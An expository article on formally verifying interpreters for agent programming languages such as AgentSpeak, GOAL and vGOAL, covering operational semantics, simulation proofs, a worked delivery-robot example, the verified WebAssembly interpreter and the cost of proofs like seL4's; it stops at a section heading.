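# Verifying the interpreters of agent programming languages: full program proofs and output checks compared

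## What an agent-language interpreter does and what it means for it to be correct

Agent programming languages, including AgentSpeak, GOAL, Gwendolen and vGOAL, are used to program autonomous systems, such as mobile robots, that must decide for themselves what to do next. A program sets out an agent's beliefs and goals, together with rules or plans for choosing actions. The interpreter is the software that reads this program and uses it to make decisions while the system runs.

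A robot's behaviour therefore depends on both its agent program and the interpreter that runs it. Researchers have long used formal verification (showing by mathematical proof or exhaustive automatic search that software has a stated property) on agent programs, but almost never on interpreters. In *Enhancing Confidence of the vGOAL Interpreter Using SAT Solving*, Yang and Holvoet (2024) knew of only one earlier paper that discussed the correctness of an interpreter's code, and it did so briefly. This gap matters because a proof about an agent program assumes that the interpreter follows the language's definition. If it doesn't, the proof no longer applies to the running robot.

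### Beliefs, goals, plans and the reasoning cycle

Many agent languages go back to the Procedural Reasoning System, which Georgeff and Lansky introduced in 1987. It chose among plans that a programmer had written in advance. Rao condensed its main features into AgentSpeak in 1996. Languages in this family are called BDI, for belief, desire and intention. In them, each term names a data structure, and Vieira, Moreira and colleagues (2007) define these structures exactly for AgentSpeak in *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication*.

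A belief is a stored fact with no variables in it, such as `free(bay1)`. A goal is either a fact the agent should make true or a question to put to its beliefs. A plan has a triggering event, a context (conditions that must follow from the beliefs) and a body, which is a sequence of actions, further goals and belief updates. In one example from the paper, news of a concert triggers a plan. Its context is that the agent likes the artist, and its body is a new goal, to book tickets. If the telephone is not busy, that goal triggers a second plan, which looks up the venue's number and calls it. An intention is a stack of partly executed plans, in this example the booking plan on top of the concert plan.

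The interpreter works through these structures in a loop called the reasoning cycle. In AgentSpeak, each pass begins when the interpreter processes a message and picks an event. It collects the plans whose trigger matches the event (the relevant plans) and keeps those whose context holds (the applicable plans). It picks one applicable plan and adds it to the intentions. Then it picks an intention, executes one step of it, and removes anything finished. Other components, outside the loop, turn sensor readings into belief changes and execute the chosen actions. The robot can therefore falsely believe that a bay is free even when the interpreter is correct.

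Yang and Holvoet explain in *vGOAL* that BDI languages select actions from a library of plans, whereas GOAL derives them from rules. vGOAL builds on GOAL and takes the same approach. Each pass of its interpreter repeats one calculation over several sets of rules, and for a small program a person can do that calculation by hand.

### A delivery robot

Take a robot that carries parcels to loading bays. It has two beliefs, `holding` (it has a parcel) and `free(bay1)`, and two rules:

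- `holding and free(bay1) → may_move(bay1)`
- `holding and free(bay2) → may_move(bay2)`

A programmer would more likely write one rule, "for every bay b, `holding and free(b) → may_move(b)`", and let the interpreter expand it. vGOAL requires a finite domain for every variable, which makes that expansion possible.

The interpreter has to produce the minimal model, which is the smallest set of facts that contains the given facts and everything the rules derive from them. It can do so by firing rules until nothing new appears:

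1. Start with the beliefs: {`holding`, `free(bay1)`}.
2. Try the rules. Both conditions of the bay 1 rule are in the set, so add `may_move(bay1)`. The bay 2 rule needs `free(bay2)`, which is missing, so it adds nothing.
3. Try the rules again. Nothing new appears, so stop.

The result is {`holding`, `free(bay1)`, `may_move(bay1)`}. The robot may drive to bay 1 and has no permission for bay 2.

Yang and Holvoet's formal definition for vGOAL calls a set M the minimal model of a theory if M satisfies every sentence of the theory and no proper subset of M does. Three candidate sets show why both conditions are necessary.

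| Candidate set | Contains the beliefs and obeys both rules? | Minimal model? |
|---|---|---|
| `holding`, `free(bay1)` | No: the bay 1 rule demands `may_move(bay1)` | No |
| `holding`, `free(bay1)`, `may_move(bay1)` | Yes | Yes |
| `holding`, `free(bay1)`, `may_move(bay1)`, `may_move(bay2)` | Yes | No: `may_move(bay2)` can go |

A rule of this form requires its conclusion only when its conditions hold, so the largest set obeys both rules. Only minimality excludes the unsupported permission to enter bay 2. Rules without negation have exactly one minimal model, because every fact the procedure adds must belong to any set that contains the beliefs and obeys the rules. vGOAL also allows negated conditions, but it forbids recursion through negation so that a minimal model still exists.

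### Operational semantics

The definition that an interpreter ought to follow is the language's operational semantics, a set of rules that fix which state may follow which. For AgentSpeak, Vieira and colleagues write a state as a tuple ⟨ag, C, M, T, s⟩. Here ag is the agent program with its current beliefs, C holds the intentions, events and pending actions, M holds the mail, T is scratch memory for the current cycle, and s names the step that the cycle has reached. One of their rules, Appl₁, covers the moment when the interpreter works out which plans are applicable. Without the parts of the state that stay the same, it comes to this:

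$$\frac{P = \text{the applicable plans} \qquad P \neq \varnothing}{(T,\ \text{check plans}) \;\to\; (T \text{ with } P \text{ stored},\ \text{select a plan})}$$

The condition is written above the line and the permitted transition below it. Under this rule, if the agent has reached the step of checking for applicable plans, and at least one relevant plan has a context that follows from the agent's current beliefs, then the agent may go on to the step of selecting a plan. The transition records the set of all such plans in the agent's scratch memory and changes nothing else. A companion rule, Appl₂, covers the case where the set is empty.

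In AgentSpeak, the delivery robot might have one plan per bay, and each plan's context would be the conditions of the matching rule. If only bay 1 is free, Appl₁ puts only the bay 1 plan in the set of applicable plans. An interpreter that also included the bay 2 plan, or changed a belief while building the set, would have taken a step that no rule permits.

In *Model checking agent programming languages*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2011) built a Java toolkit, the Agent Infrastructure Layer, in which each semantic rule becomes a class with two main methods. One method tests the condition above the line and the other carries out the change below it. Both call further code that matches terms, filters plans and edits stacks, and a mistake anywhere in that code changes what the rule does. Dennis and colleagues left verification of the Java code outside the scope of their work. They also reported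 that their GOAL interpreter implemented a variant of the published semantics, with no proof that the two were equivalent.

### Three questions about correctness

People who call an agent system correct may be answering any of three separate questions.

One question is whether the agent program meets its requirements. *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals* counts a GOAL agent as correct when its program realises its initial goals, and proves this for a shopping agent that has to buy two books. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024) requires more of a sound vGOAL specification, which must achieve all its goals and also yield only safe decisions under all realistic circumstances, including errors. If the programmer had left `holding` out of the bay 1 rule, the robot would have permission to drive there without a parcel, and even a correct interpreter would grant that permission.

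Implementation correctness means that the interpreter follows the language's semantics for every program that could be written in the language, including bad ones. For the delivery robot, a proof of this would establish that the robot acts on the bay rules as the language defines them, but not that the rules are sensible.

The semantics itself may not be what people intended, and a proof can compare it with nothing firmer than the designers' wishes. In *Semantics for the Jason Variant of AgentSpeak*, Bordini and Hübner write that they kept adding features to Jason, a widely used platform that runs a variant of AgentSpeak, often at users' request, and that the formal semantics lagged behind. One example is the rule Appl₂. In the version by Vieira and colleagues, an event with no applicable plan disappears, and any intention waiting on it can disappear too, although they noted that practical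 systems normally start a failure-handling mechanism at that point. Bordini and Hübner rewrote the rule so that a failed goal produces a new event, to which the programmer can attach a clean-up plan. A strict proof against the older rule would have rejected the failure handling that Jason's designers wanted, while approving an interpreter that silently dropped a delivery whenever both bays were full.

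### Implementation correctness as a simulation

Proving that an interpreter follows its semantics requires a definition that compares two machines. The abstract machine is the semantics, with states s and the transitions that its rules permit. The concrete machine is the interpreter, whose state c includes everything in its memory, such as caches and loop counters. A relation R links their states, where R(c, s) means that c represents s. For example, a hash table with the entries `holding` and `free(bay1)` represents the belief set that contains those two facts, regardless of the order in which the table stores them.

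The interpreter is correct if such a relation exists with two properties. Every starting state of the interpreter represents a starting state of the semantics. And whenever c represents s and the interpreter steps from c to c′, the semantics can get from s to some s′ that c′ represents:

$$R(c,s) \;\wedge\; c \to c' \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; \exists s'.\;\; s \to^{*} s' \;\wedge\; R(c',s')$$

The star means "in zero or more steps". Zero steps must be allowed because much of what an interpreter does, such as enlarging a table, corresponds to no step in the semantics.

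This definition is too weak on its own, because a relation that links every c to every s satisfies it trivially. The two machines must also agree on what an outsider can observe. *On the Refinement of Liveness Properties of Distributed Systems* (Attie, 2008) uses a version called forward simulation, which includes this requirement. When the implementation performs an external action, the matching stretch of the specification must contain that same action and otherwise only internal ones. When the implementation takes an internal step, the matching stretch must contain only internal actions, and it may be empty.

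By induction, safety properties therefore carry over from the semantics to the interpreter. The interpreter starts in some c₀ that represents some s₀. If it steps to c₁, the semantics can reach an s₁ that c₁ represents, and the same argument applies from there. So every run of the interpreter has a counterpart in the semantics with the same sequence of visible events. A safety property states that something bad never happens, for example that the robot never drives to a bay that it does not believe is free. If the running robot violated the property, it would do so after finitely many steps, and the semantics would then contain a run with the same violation, provided that belief changes from the sensors count as visible events. A proof that no run of the semantics violates the property therefore covers every run of the interpreter too.

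The definition does not guarantee progress, because it never requires the interpreter to take a step. An interpreter that freezes as soon as it has loaded the program satisfies the definition, since it has no steps to match. So does one that rearranges its tables forever, since each rearrangement is matched by zero semantic steps. A robot running either interpreter would be safe but would never deliver a parcel. Attie gives the example of a database. A simulation preserves the safety property that the database never gives an incorrect response, but a simulation alone does not preserve the liveness property that every query eventually gets a response.

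Proving liveness takes extra work, and the amount depends on the claim. For the minimal-model calculation, the argument is short because only finitely many facts exist and each pass over the rules either adds one or ends the calculation. For a claim such as "every parcel eventually reaches a bay", Attie strengthens the simulation. He describes live runs using pairs of state sets, Red and Green. A run satisfies a pair if passing through Red infinitely often means that it also passes through Green infinitely often. For the robot, Red could be the states in which a permitted move is waiting and Green the states in which the robot has just moved. The strengthened simulation must relate the two machines' pairs as well as their states. It then guarantees that every live run of the interpreter matches a live run of the semantics.

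### Choices that the semantics leaves open

Each step of the interpreter must have a counterpart in the semantics, but the semantics may permit many steps that the interpreter never takes. Agent languages leave many choices open. Doan, Yao and colleagues (2014), in *Verifying Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Programs*, count up to three selections in each Jason cycle: an event, an applicable plan and an intention. Vieira and colleagues leave these selections to functions that the agent's programmer supplies. In GOAL, several actions may be possible at once, and Dennis and colleagues note that its semantics does not directly specify how an agent selects among them.

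Suppose bay 2 also becomes free. The minimal model now contains both `may_move(bay1)` and `may_move(bay2)`, and if the semantics leaves the choice open, the robot may go to either bay. An interpreter that always takes the first option sends the robot to bay 1 every time. It is still correct, because the definition requires only a step that the semantics permits, and driving to bay 1 is such a step. The toolkit of Dennis and colleagues likewise takes the first applicable plan in the list and the first intention in the queue, unless a language overrides this behaviour.

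Doan and colleagues needed a stricter relation, weak bisimulation, which requires matching in both directions. They used it to prove that programs in Jason and in 3APL, another BDI language, keep their behaviour when translated into the team's own language. The first-option interpreter would fail this standard because the semantics allows a move to bay 2 that the interpreter never makes. The standard makes sense for a translation that people will verify in place of the original program, but it is too strict for an interpreter because it would rule out any fixed way of settling an open choice.

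A fixed choice can still cause problems. Xu, Rivoalen and colleagues observe in *CAN-verify* that Gwendolen selects only the first applicable plan, whereas the semantics of such languages usually allows any of them. They argue that verifying such an implementation may give little insight into how the semantics was meant to work. An agent program that passes every check on a first-option interpreter may misbehave on another interpreter that is also correct but chooses differently. A fixed choice can also stop an agent from making progress. If something blocks the road to bay 1 while the bay itself stays free, the first-option robot may keep trying bay 1 forever, even though bay 2 is open.

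The interpreter also has no freedom where the language definition fixes the choice. If the programmer has supplied a selection function that picks the nearest bay, the semantics allows only that choice, and an interpreter that ignores the function and takes the first plan in the list is wrong.

### How a faulty interpreter defeats a verified program

It is easy to prove from the semantics that the delivery robot drives to a bay only if it believes the bay is free. The robot drives there only if the minimal model contains permission to do so, and only a rule with `free` for that bay among its conditions can add that permission.

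Suppose the interpreter saves time by starting each calculation from the previous cycle's result instead of from the beliefs alone. In the first cycle it correctly derives `may_move(bay1)`. Before the robot sets off, another vehicle takes the bay, and the sensing component deletes `free(bay1)`. The minimal model is now just {`holding`}, but the interpreter starts from the old result minus the deleted belief, which is {`holding`, `may_move(bay1)`}. No rule fires, so `may_move(bay1)` stays in the result and the robot drives into an occupied bay.

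The program has not changed, and the proof about it is still valid. The simulation has failed because no run from a semantic state whose only belief is `holding` begins with a drive to bay 1. Tests could easily miss the fault, because it appears only when a belief disappears between one cycle and the next. The faulty set obeys both rules and violates only the minimality condition.

That bug is invented, but vGOAL's designers, Yang and Holvoet, document a real mismatch with a similar effect in *Bridging the Semantic Gap in vGOAL for Verifiable Autonomous Decision-Making*. It arose between the vGOAL interpreter and the language's model checker, a tool that automatically explores every reachable state of a program. Both implemented vGOAL's semantics, but they differed on when the next state begins. The model checker started the next state only after all robots had finished their current actions,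 whereas the interpreter started it as soon as any one of them had. In their example, two robots travel by separate intermediate stops to a shared destination, and Robot1 has priority if both ask for it at once. In the model checker, both always ask at once, so Robot1 always gets the destination first. In the running system, whichever robot reaches its intermediate stop first gets it. An engineer could therefore verify that Robot1 always goes first even though Robot2 can get there first in the running system.

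Such a difference between the verified behaviour and the interpreter's actual behaviour is called a semantic gap. Yang and Holvoet closed this one by making the interpreter wait for every robot too, because giving the model checker the interpreter's timing would have increased the number of states exponentially. Fast robots now wait for slow ones, but programmers can reduce the delay by splitting long journeys into shorter moves.

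## How a full proof of an interpreter is built, and how far agent languages have got

A full proof of an interpreter is a simulation of the kind defined above, worked out in a proof assistant. A proof assistant is software, such as Isabelle/HOL, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean, in which people write definitions and proofs and a small kernel checks every step. The work starts with the language definition, continues with the interpreter and the lemmas that connect the two, and ends with code that a machine can run. Researchers have completed all of this work for WebAssembly, a low-level language that web browsers execute. For agent languages, they have completed only parts of it, mostly for simplified versions of the languages.

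### From the definition to an interpreter

The first thing to write is the operational semantics. In a proof assistant it usually takes the form of an inductive relation, which means that a transition exists exactly when one of the rules produces it. The delivery robot needs only one such rule to derive its permissions. Let M be the set of facts derived so far, and let K_r and h_r be the conditions and the conclusion of rule r in the agent program:

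$$\frac{r \in \text{program} \qquad K_r \subseteq M \qquad h_r \notin M}{M \;\to\; M \cup \{h_r\}}$$

This is the firing procedure from the previous section written as a transition, in which a rule may add its conclusion if all its conditions are in M. *Mechanized semantics* (2010), a set of lecture notes on this kind of work in Coq, also covers several other styles of definition and proves them equivalent. People have to read the rules typed into the proof assistant to check that they match the published ones.

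The next step is the interpreter, which is easiest to write inside the proof assistant, as a function that computes the next state. Proof assistants generally accept a function only if it terminates, but the reasoning cycle repeats for as long as the robot runs, so the function usually covers one cycle or takes a limit on the number of steps. Verifying an existing interpreter is harder. If it is written in Java, the proof requires a formal semantics of Java in the same proof assistant, and it has to cover Java's objects, exceptions and libraries as well as the agent language.

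A function returns one answer, but the semantics may permit several, so the author also has to settle every open choice. One way is to write a fixed choice into the function, such as the first applicable plan. It is more useful to let the function take a selection function as an extra input, and to prove the theorem for every selection function that returns a member of the set it receives. A programmer who wants the robot to prefer the nearest bay can then add that preference without redoing the proof, and only has to show that it always picks one of the permitted bays. The order in which rules fire is also an open choice, but it does not affect the outcome, because every order leads to the same minimal model.

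### A simulation lemma for the delivery robot

Once the relation and the function are defined, most of the remaining proof consists of one lemma for each kind of step the interpreter can take. The lemma for firing a rule is short enough to prove in full.

A naive interpreter rechecks every condition of every rule on each pass. A faster one keeps a counter for each rule, which holds the number of conditions still missing. Its state is a pair (D, n), where D is the set of facts it has derived and n_r is the counter of rule r. It fires a rule r as follows:

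1. Check that n_r is zero and that h_r is not yet in D.
2. Add h_r to D.
3. Subtract one from the counter of every rule that has h_r among its conditions.

The semantics contains no counters, so the relation R between the two machines has to fix what they mean. That is the invariant the lemma needs:

$$R\big((D,n),\,M\big) \;\iff\; D = M \;\;\wedge\;\; n_r = |K_r \setminus M| \;\text{ for every rule } r$$

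In words, the interpreter has derived the same facts as the semantics, and each counter equals the number of that rule's conditions that are not among them. When the robot has a parcel and only bay 1 is free, the interpreter goes through two states:

| | Facts in D | Counter of the bay 1 rule | Counter of the bay 2 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | `holding`, `free(bay1)` | 0 | 1 |
| After firing the bay 1 rule | `holding`, `free(bay1)`, `may_move(bay1)` | 0 | 1 |

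The lemma is that if R((D, n), M) holds and the interpreter fires rule r, then the semantics permits the step from M to M ∪ {h_r}, and R holds between the two new states.

The semantics permits the step because both premises of the semantic rule hold. The interpreter checked that n_r was zero, so by the invariant no condition of r is missing from M. It also checked that h_r was not in D, and since D equals M, h_r was not in M either.

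The last part of the proof shows that the invariant still holds after the step. D and M have both gained h_r, so they are still equal. If h_r is a condition of some rule q, that condition was missing before the step and is present after it, so q's number of missing conditions and its counter both drop by one. If h_r is not a condition of q, neither number changes.

Without the second half of the invariant, the argument fails at its first line, because nothing connects a zero counter with the conditions it should count. The proof also treats K_r as a set, an assumption that is easy to miss. A programmer might write `holding and holding → may_signal`. An interpreter that counts repeated conditions separately sets this rule's counter to 2, subtracts one when `holding` arrives, and never fires the rule. Anyone trying to prove that a freshly loaded program satisfies the invariant would find the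 error, because the counter is 2 but only one condition is missing.

Two short arguments, one about the start of the calculation and one about the end, turn the lemma into a theorem about the whole calculation. At the start, D must equal the current beliefs. The faulty interpreter of the previous section fails this condition because it began from the last cycle's result, so its D contains `may_move(bay1)` when the only belief is `holding`. At the end, every rule either has a counter above zero or has its conclusion in D, so the invariant implies that M satisfies all the rules. M also contains nothing superfluous, for the reason given in the previous section, so it is the minimal model.

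The lemma does not hold in this form for rules with negated conditions, because a new fact can turn a satisfied condition into a missing one, and a counter would have to increase. vGOAL bans recursion through negation, so the interpreter can avoid this problem by processing the rules in layers and finishing deriving a fact before any rule tests for its absence. The proof then needs an invariant for each layer.

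### From sets to running code

The lemma treats D as a mathematical set. An efficient interpreter would number the facts and store D as an array of bits, where bit i is 1 exactly when fact i is in D. Each operation on the array needs a small proof that it does what the corresponding set operation does. Keeping these proofs separate from the simulation lemma means nobody has to reason about memory and rules at the same time.

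Mendez and Kampik (2025), in *Can Proof Assistants Verify Multi-Agent Systems?*, give a small example. They define the length of a list in two ways. The first is a simple recursive definition that is easy to reason about, but on an average computer it overflows the stack at 10,000 elements. The second keeps a running total, which avoids the overflow. Their proof in the Lean proof assistant first shows that starting the total at k instead of zero makes the answer k larger, which implies that the two definitions always agree. They can then run the second, which is fast, and use the first in every later proof.

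Neither definition changes data in place. When a program updates arrays in place, a write in one part can alter what another part reads. If the robot's bit array and its counters overlapped in memory by mistake, setting a bit would corrupt a counter, so the proof has to rule out any overlap.

The last stage is to produce executable code. Isabelle can export functions written in a suitable fragment of its logic as ML, OCaml, Haskell or Scala, which an ordinary compiler then turns into an executable. Isabelle's kernel checks neither the export tool nor the compiler, so both belong to the trusted base. A compiler that had been proved correct would shrink that base, and *Mechanized semantics* works through such a proof for a compiler that produces code for a simple virtual machine.

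### What agent languages add

The WebAssembly rule for addition takes two numbers off a stack and puts their sum back. The premise of AgentSpeak's rule Appl₁, by contrast, involves all the relevant plans whose context follows from the beliefs. The rule writes "follows from" as a single symbol, but the interpreter implements it as a search procedure, which needs its own correctness proof before work on the lemma for Appl₁ can start.

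This proof has to go in both directions, because either kind of error makes the interpreter store the wrong set of plans. If the procedure accepts a context that does not follow from the beliefs, the set includes a plan that the semantics excludes. If the procedure misses a context that does follow, the set lacks a plan that belongs in it. In *Towards Verifying GOAL Agents in Isabelle/HOL* (2021), Jensen proved that a set of inference rules for propositional logic derives only valid formulas. Jensen skipped the converse, that the rules derive every valid formula, as much harder and not needed for the purpose, but an interpreter proof would need it.

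Contexts may also contain variables. *Encoding BDI Syntax with Theories in Event-B* (Xu, Rivière and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a rover that travels along a chain of waypoints. One of its plans applies when the rover is at X, the next waypoint is Y and the battery is not empty, and the plan's body moves the rover from X to Y. For this plan, the query has to return values for X and Y rather than just yes or no, and the lemma has to cover which values are acceptable.

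Failure handling causes a different difficulty. The Conceptual Agent Notation, or CAN, is a language that extends AgentSpeak with failure recovery, among other features. Archibald, Calder and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling and Verifying BDI Agents with Bigraphs*, illustrate it with an agent that has to get to a conference. The agent owns a car and the venue is within driving distance, so it picks the plan to drive and keeps the plan to fly as a backup. It then turns out that the agent does not believe the car works, so it cannot carry out the first action of the driving plan and switches to flying. The rule for the switch is:

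$$\frac{P_1 \neq \text{nil} \qquad \langle B, P_1\rangle \not\to \qquad \langle B, P_2\rangle \to \langle B', P_2'\rangle}{\langle B,\; P_1 \rhd P_2\rangle \;\to\; \langle B', P_2'\rangle}$$

B is the set of beliefs, P₁ ▷ P₂ means "carry out P₁ and keep P₂ as a backup", and nil is a finished plan. The struck-out arrow means that no rule of the language allows P₁ to take a step. This is awkward to prove because, to justify an interpreter that gives up on a plan, the prover has to show that none of the rules that might have allowed the plan to continue applies. Anyone who later adds a rule to the language has to revisit this part of the proof.

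Jensen, Hindriks and Villadsen, in *On using Theorem Proving for Cognitive Agent-oriented Programming* (2021), cite a finding by Winikoff and Cranefield that failure handling significantly increases the number of possible behaviours of a BDI agent. This is a serious problem for testing. A simulation proof is less affected because its length depends mainly on the number of rules, and each lemma covers every run in which its rule occurs.

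A proof that covers messages has to account for things outside the interpreter. The AgentSpeak state has a component for mail, and the relation R has to specify which messages belong in it, including any that have reached a buffer but that the interpreter has not read. With several agents, one interpreter receives what another sends, so a proof about the whole system needs an assumption about the network, such as that it delivers messages unaltered.

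The environment is harder still to handle, because it can change while the interpreter is running. Suppose the robot's sensing component can delete a belief at any moment. If it removes `free(bay1)` from D while the bay 1 rule's counter is at zero, and doesn't update the counter, the interpreter fires a rule whose condition is no longer in D. Every interpreter step still matches the code in the lemma, but the sensing component broke the invariant between two steps. A designer can prevent this by applying sensor changes only between cycles and recomputing the counters each time. The semantics then needs a transition for belief changes at that point, and the proof needs a lemma for that transition.

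### What researchers have proved about agent languages

Of these works, *An AgentSpeak Meta-interpreter and Its Applications* (Winikoff, 2006) comes closest to addressing whether an interpreter is correct. A meta-interpreter is an interpreter written in the language it interprets. Winikoff presented one for AgentSpeak at a workshop in 2005, with a proof of its correctness, and used it to extend the language and add features to the implementation. Such changes are easy to try because they only require changing an AgentSpeak program. But the meta-interpreter runs on another AgentSpeak interpreter, which the proof has to assume is correct. If that interpreter evaluates plan contexts wrongly, the meta-interpreter can go wrong too. The paper cites no proof assistant, so the proof was presumably done by hand.

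Jensen's work on GOAL uses a proof assistant to study agents, not their interpreter. The 2021 paper formalises mental states, which are pairs of beliefs and goals. The beliefs must be consistent, every goal must be achievable, and the agent must not already believe that it has achieved any of its goals. The Isabelle type that Jensen chose allows any pair of sets, so a separate definition states these conditions. They are an invariant, like the one about the robot's counters, so every operation that changes a mental state needs a proof that they still hold.

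*Machine-checked Verification of Cognitive Agents* (Jensen, 2022) completed the framework by adding actions, transitions, infinite runs and a temporal logic. A transition from one mental state to another exists if the agent has an action whose condition holds in the first state and performing it yields the second. The main theorems reduce claims about whole runs to claims about single actions. For instance, checking each action separately is enough to show that one property holds until another becomes true. Jensen used this to prove that an agent sent to fetch a block from another room eventually believes it has collected the block.

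Several things separate this result from a verified GOAL interpreter:

- Jensen outlined elsewhere how to translate GOAL program code into the logic, but did not formalise the translation in Isabelle. The block-fetching agent is a much simplified version of a real program.
- The framework specifies each action by what holds before and after it. To get an actual update of the beliefs, Jensen proves that a suitable update function exists and then uses an operator that means "some function with this property". That is enough for a proof, but it gives a computer nothing to execute.
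- The logic is propositional, there is only one agent, and nothing except the agent's own actions changes its mental state.
- The runs are fair, which means that every action gets its turn again and again. The proofs that an agent eventually reaches a goal depend on this. An interpreter that always takes the first possible action may not be fair, and the proofs would then not apply to it even if every one of its steps were correct.

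The framework does supply a machine-checked definition of a core of GOAL, against which somebody could prove an interpreter correct.

Archibald and colleagues translated CAN into bigraphs. A bigraph is a graph whose nodes can be nested and linked, and it changes by reaction rules that replace one pattern with another. The translation gives beliefs, desires, intentions and plans a region each. Archibald and colleagues proved it faithful by showing that a finite sequence of reaction rules encodes each CAN rule. This resembles a simulation proof, and a tool called BigraphER can run the encoding. The result as they summarise it goes from CAN to bigraphs, but implementation correctness requires the other direction, that CAN permits everything the running model does.

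The encoding also serves a different purpose from an interpreter on a robot. All external events are waiting when a run begins, and the model contains no environment. CAN-verify, which Xu and colleagues built on the encoding, is a tool for examining an agent at design time. It can run a CAN program, but it only records what the actions would change and does not carry them out. Anyone who then deploys the agent on another interpreter still needs to know whether that interpreter is correct.

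The 2026 Event-B work by Xu and colleagues deals with an earlier stage. Event-B is a method for describing a system as a state with events that change it, and for proving that certain conditions always hold. They encoded the syntax of CAN in Event-B and showed that each well-formed piece of CAN has a distinct counterpart there. They left the operational semantics as their next step, so the model does not yet define how an agent selects a plan, but it already supports some proofs about beliefs and actions. In the rover example, the condition "the battery is never empty" was false because the plan for moving on required only a non-empty battery, so a rover with a low battery could drain it by moving. The proof succeeded once the plan required a full battery.

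The paper by Mendez and Kampik starts from code meant to run, written in a language called Soda. One translator turns this code into Scala to run it, and another turns part of it into Lean for proofs. Their example is a market in which a mediator transfers items and money between agents. Besides the result about list lengths, they proved that updating an entry never changes the length of the list, so a sale neither creates nor destroys an item. The market handled around 4,000 transactions per second in their larger tests. They have left verifying agents' reasoning loops to future work.

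Even for the market, the Lean proofs do not fully cover the Scala program. Mendez and Kampik state that the translation into Scala is sound but do not prove it. Lean cannot check the Java libraries the program uses, or the Scala library through which the agents would communicate. Soda's natural numbers are unbounded in Lean but become machine integers in Scala, where a large enough sum wraps round to a negative value.

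No agent interpreter released in 2025 or 2026 appears to have both a machine-checked proof and code fit for deployment. *Formal Verification of BDI Agents* (Wright, Dennis and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, with a model of a small language called SimpleBDI in Isabelle/HOL. According to Xu and colleagues, the model keeps beliefs, goals and plans in a record and describes the steps of the reasoning cycle as operations with preconditions and postconditions. Most work in this area does not go as far as formally modelling the cycle itself. However, SimpleBDI's plans contain only actions and cannot set further goals, so a SimpleBDI agent could not use a second plan to book concert tickets, as the AgentSpeak agent described earlier does.

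### WasmRef-Isabelle, a finished example

WebAssembly is an example of how to build a full proof of an interpreter. Its official standard includes a formal semantics, which few languages have. Conrad Watt turned an early version into definitions in Isabelle, and *Mechanising and Verifying the WebAssembly Specification* presents them with an executable interpreter and its proof. Work on a related proof about WebAssembly's type system exposed several problems in the official specification, so the formalisation was useful before anyone had a fast interpreter.

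WebAssembly's rules for instantiation, which loads a program into memory before it runs, show why a proof is needed to connect a relation to a function. Trela (2022) points out in *Extending a WebAssembly formalisation* that the official definition of instantiation is circular. Loading the program requires the starting values of its global variables, and computing those values requires the loaded program. A relation can be circular because it only has to specify which results are acceptable. A function has to compute the parts in some order, so the interpreter uses a different procedure, which earlier work had proved equivalent to the official definition.

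Watt's first interpreter was correct but slow. It stored memory as an immutable list, so reaching an item took longer as the list grew. Watt then wrote a faster interpreter, now called WasmRef-Isabelle, that uses arrays. Trela proved it sound by comparing it with the slow one, function by function. The proof therefore has two steps, one from the specification to the slow interpreter and one from the slow interpreter to the fast one. In the robot example, the slow interpreter corresponds to the version with sets and the fast one to the version with bits.

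The arrays caused most of the difficulty, since functions in Isabelle/HOL cannot change anything in place. The Imperative HOL library gets round this by treating a program that changes memory as a function that takes the old contents and returns a result and the new contents. To reason about such programs, Trela used separation logic, in which a statement describes one part of memory and guarantees that an operation on it leaves the rest unchanged. For a write to the robot's bit array, the statement would mention only that array, and the invariant about the counters would still hold without further work. In a later talk, Trela said that some things had not gone smoothly, including memory shared by several parts of the program and functions that take other functions as inputs.

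The proof uncovered a bug in the fast interpreter, which Trela fixed. The interpreter had already passed the WebAssembly test suite, apparently with the bug in it.

The final theorem is that whenever the interpreter finishes successfully, its result agrees with the specification. It does not guarantee that the interpreter finishes, so it has the same limit as the simulation in the previous section. Isabelle exports the interpreter to OCaml. According to Trela, the OCaml compiler, Isabelle's export tool and some custom translations from Isabelle into OCaml must be trusted without proof. In Trela's figures, the verified program's slowest test took less than a second, compared with 48 seconds for the official reference interpreter. An industry group now uses the program to test other WebAssembly software.

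A comparable interpreter for GOAL could start from Jensen's transition relation, much as Watt started from the WebAssembly standard. Its developers would have to replace the unspecified belief update with an executable one and write a sound and complete procedure for logical queries. They would also have to add variables, messages and a changing environment to the relation so that it described the language people actually use. Arrays and exported code would come after that.

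## What a full proof costs and why it is rarely attempted

Nobody has finished a full proof of an interpreter for an agent language, so any estimate of the effort has to start from proofs of other software. Good records exist for seL4, an operating-system kernel, and CompCert, a C compiler. Records are less complete for CakeML, a compiler for a dialect of the language ML, and CertrBPF, a small interpreter for microcontrollers.

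### Measured costs

seL4 controls memory and passes messages between programs. Klein (2009) gives its size as 8,700 lines of C and the size of its Isabelle/HOL proof as 200,000 lines, including libraries and generated parts. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, and the proof took about 20. About 9 of those 20 went into things that another project could reuse, such as proof automation and a framework for reasoning about C. The other 11 went into the proof of seL4 itself. Klein expected that a team doing the same for a new kernel would need 6 person-years for the proof and 8 in total. A standard cost model puts a kernel of this size at 4 person-years with no proof at all.

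Other accounts of the project differ slightly. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, puts the total at about 25 person-years and counts 7,500 lines of C as verified, because the proof leaves out the kernel's startup code. Heiser (2009) divides the 25 person-years into 12 for verifying the kernel, 10 for formal frameworks, and the rest for design, coding and testing.

CompCert took much less work. Its Coq development, which includes the compiler itself, has 42,000 lines and took about 3 person-years. About 14% of the lines define the compiler, 10% define the languages it handles, and 76% prove that a compiled program behaves like its source.

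CertrBPF is closer to an agent interpreter, although it runs a simple bytecode. Its developers wrote the interpreter as a Coq function, used a tool to translate it into C, and then proved that the C code behaves like the function. They also proved that no bytecode program can crash the interpreter or reach memory outside its own regions.

| Project | Program | Proof | Lines of proof per line of program | Person-years |
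|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,700 lines of C | 200,000 lines | 23 | about 20, plus 2.2 for the kernel |
| CompCert | about 5,900 lines of Coq | about 32,000 lines | 5 | about 3, including the compiler |
| CertrBPF's interpreter | 3,200 lines of Coq | about 16,000 lines | 5 | – |

Myreen (2019) names four people for CakeML's initial effort, which ran from 2012 to 2014 and produced verified parsing, type inference and compilation. That list is the closest thing to an effort figure for CakeML. If nobody else contributed, the work took at most 12 person-years, which assumes all four worked full time for three years, and probably much less.

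### What makes a proof expensive

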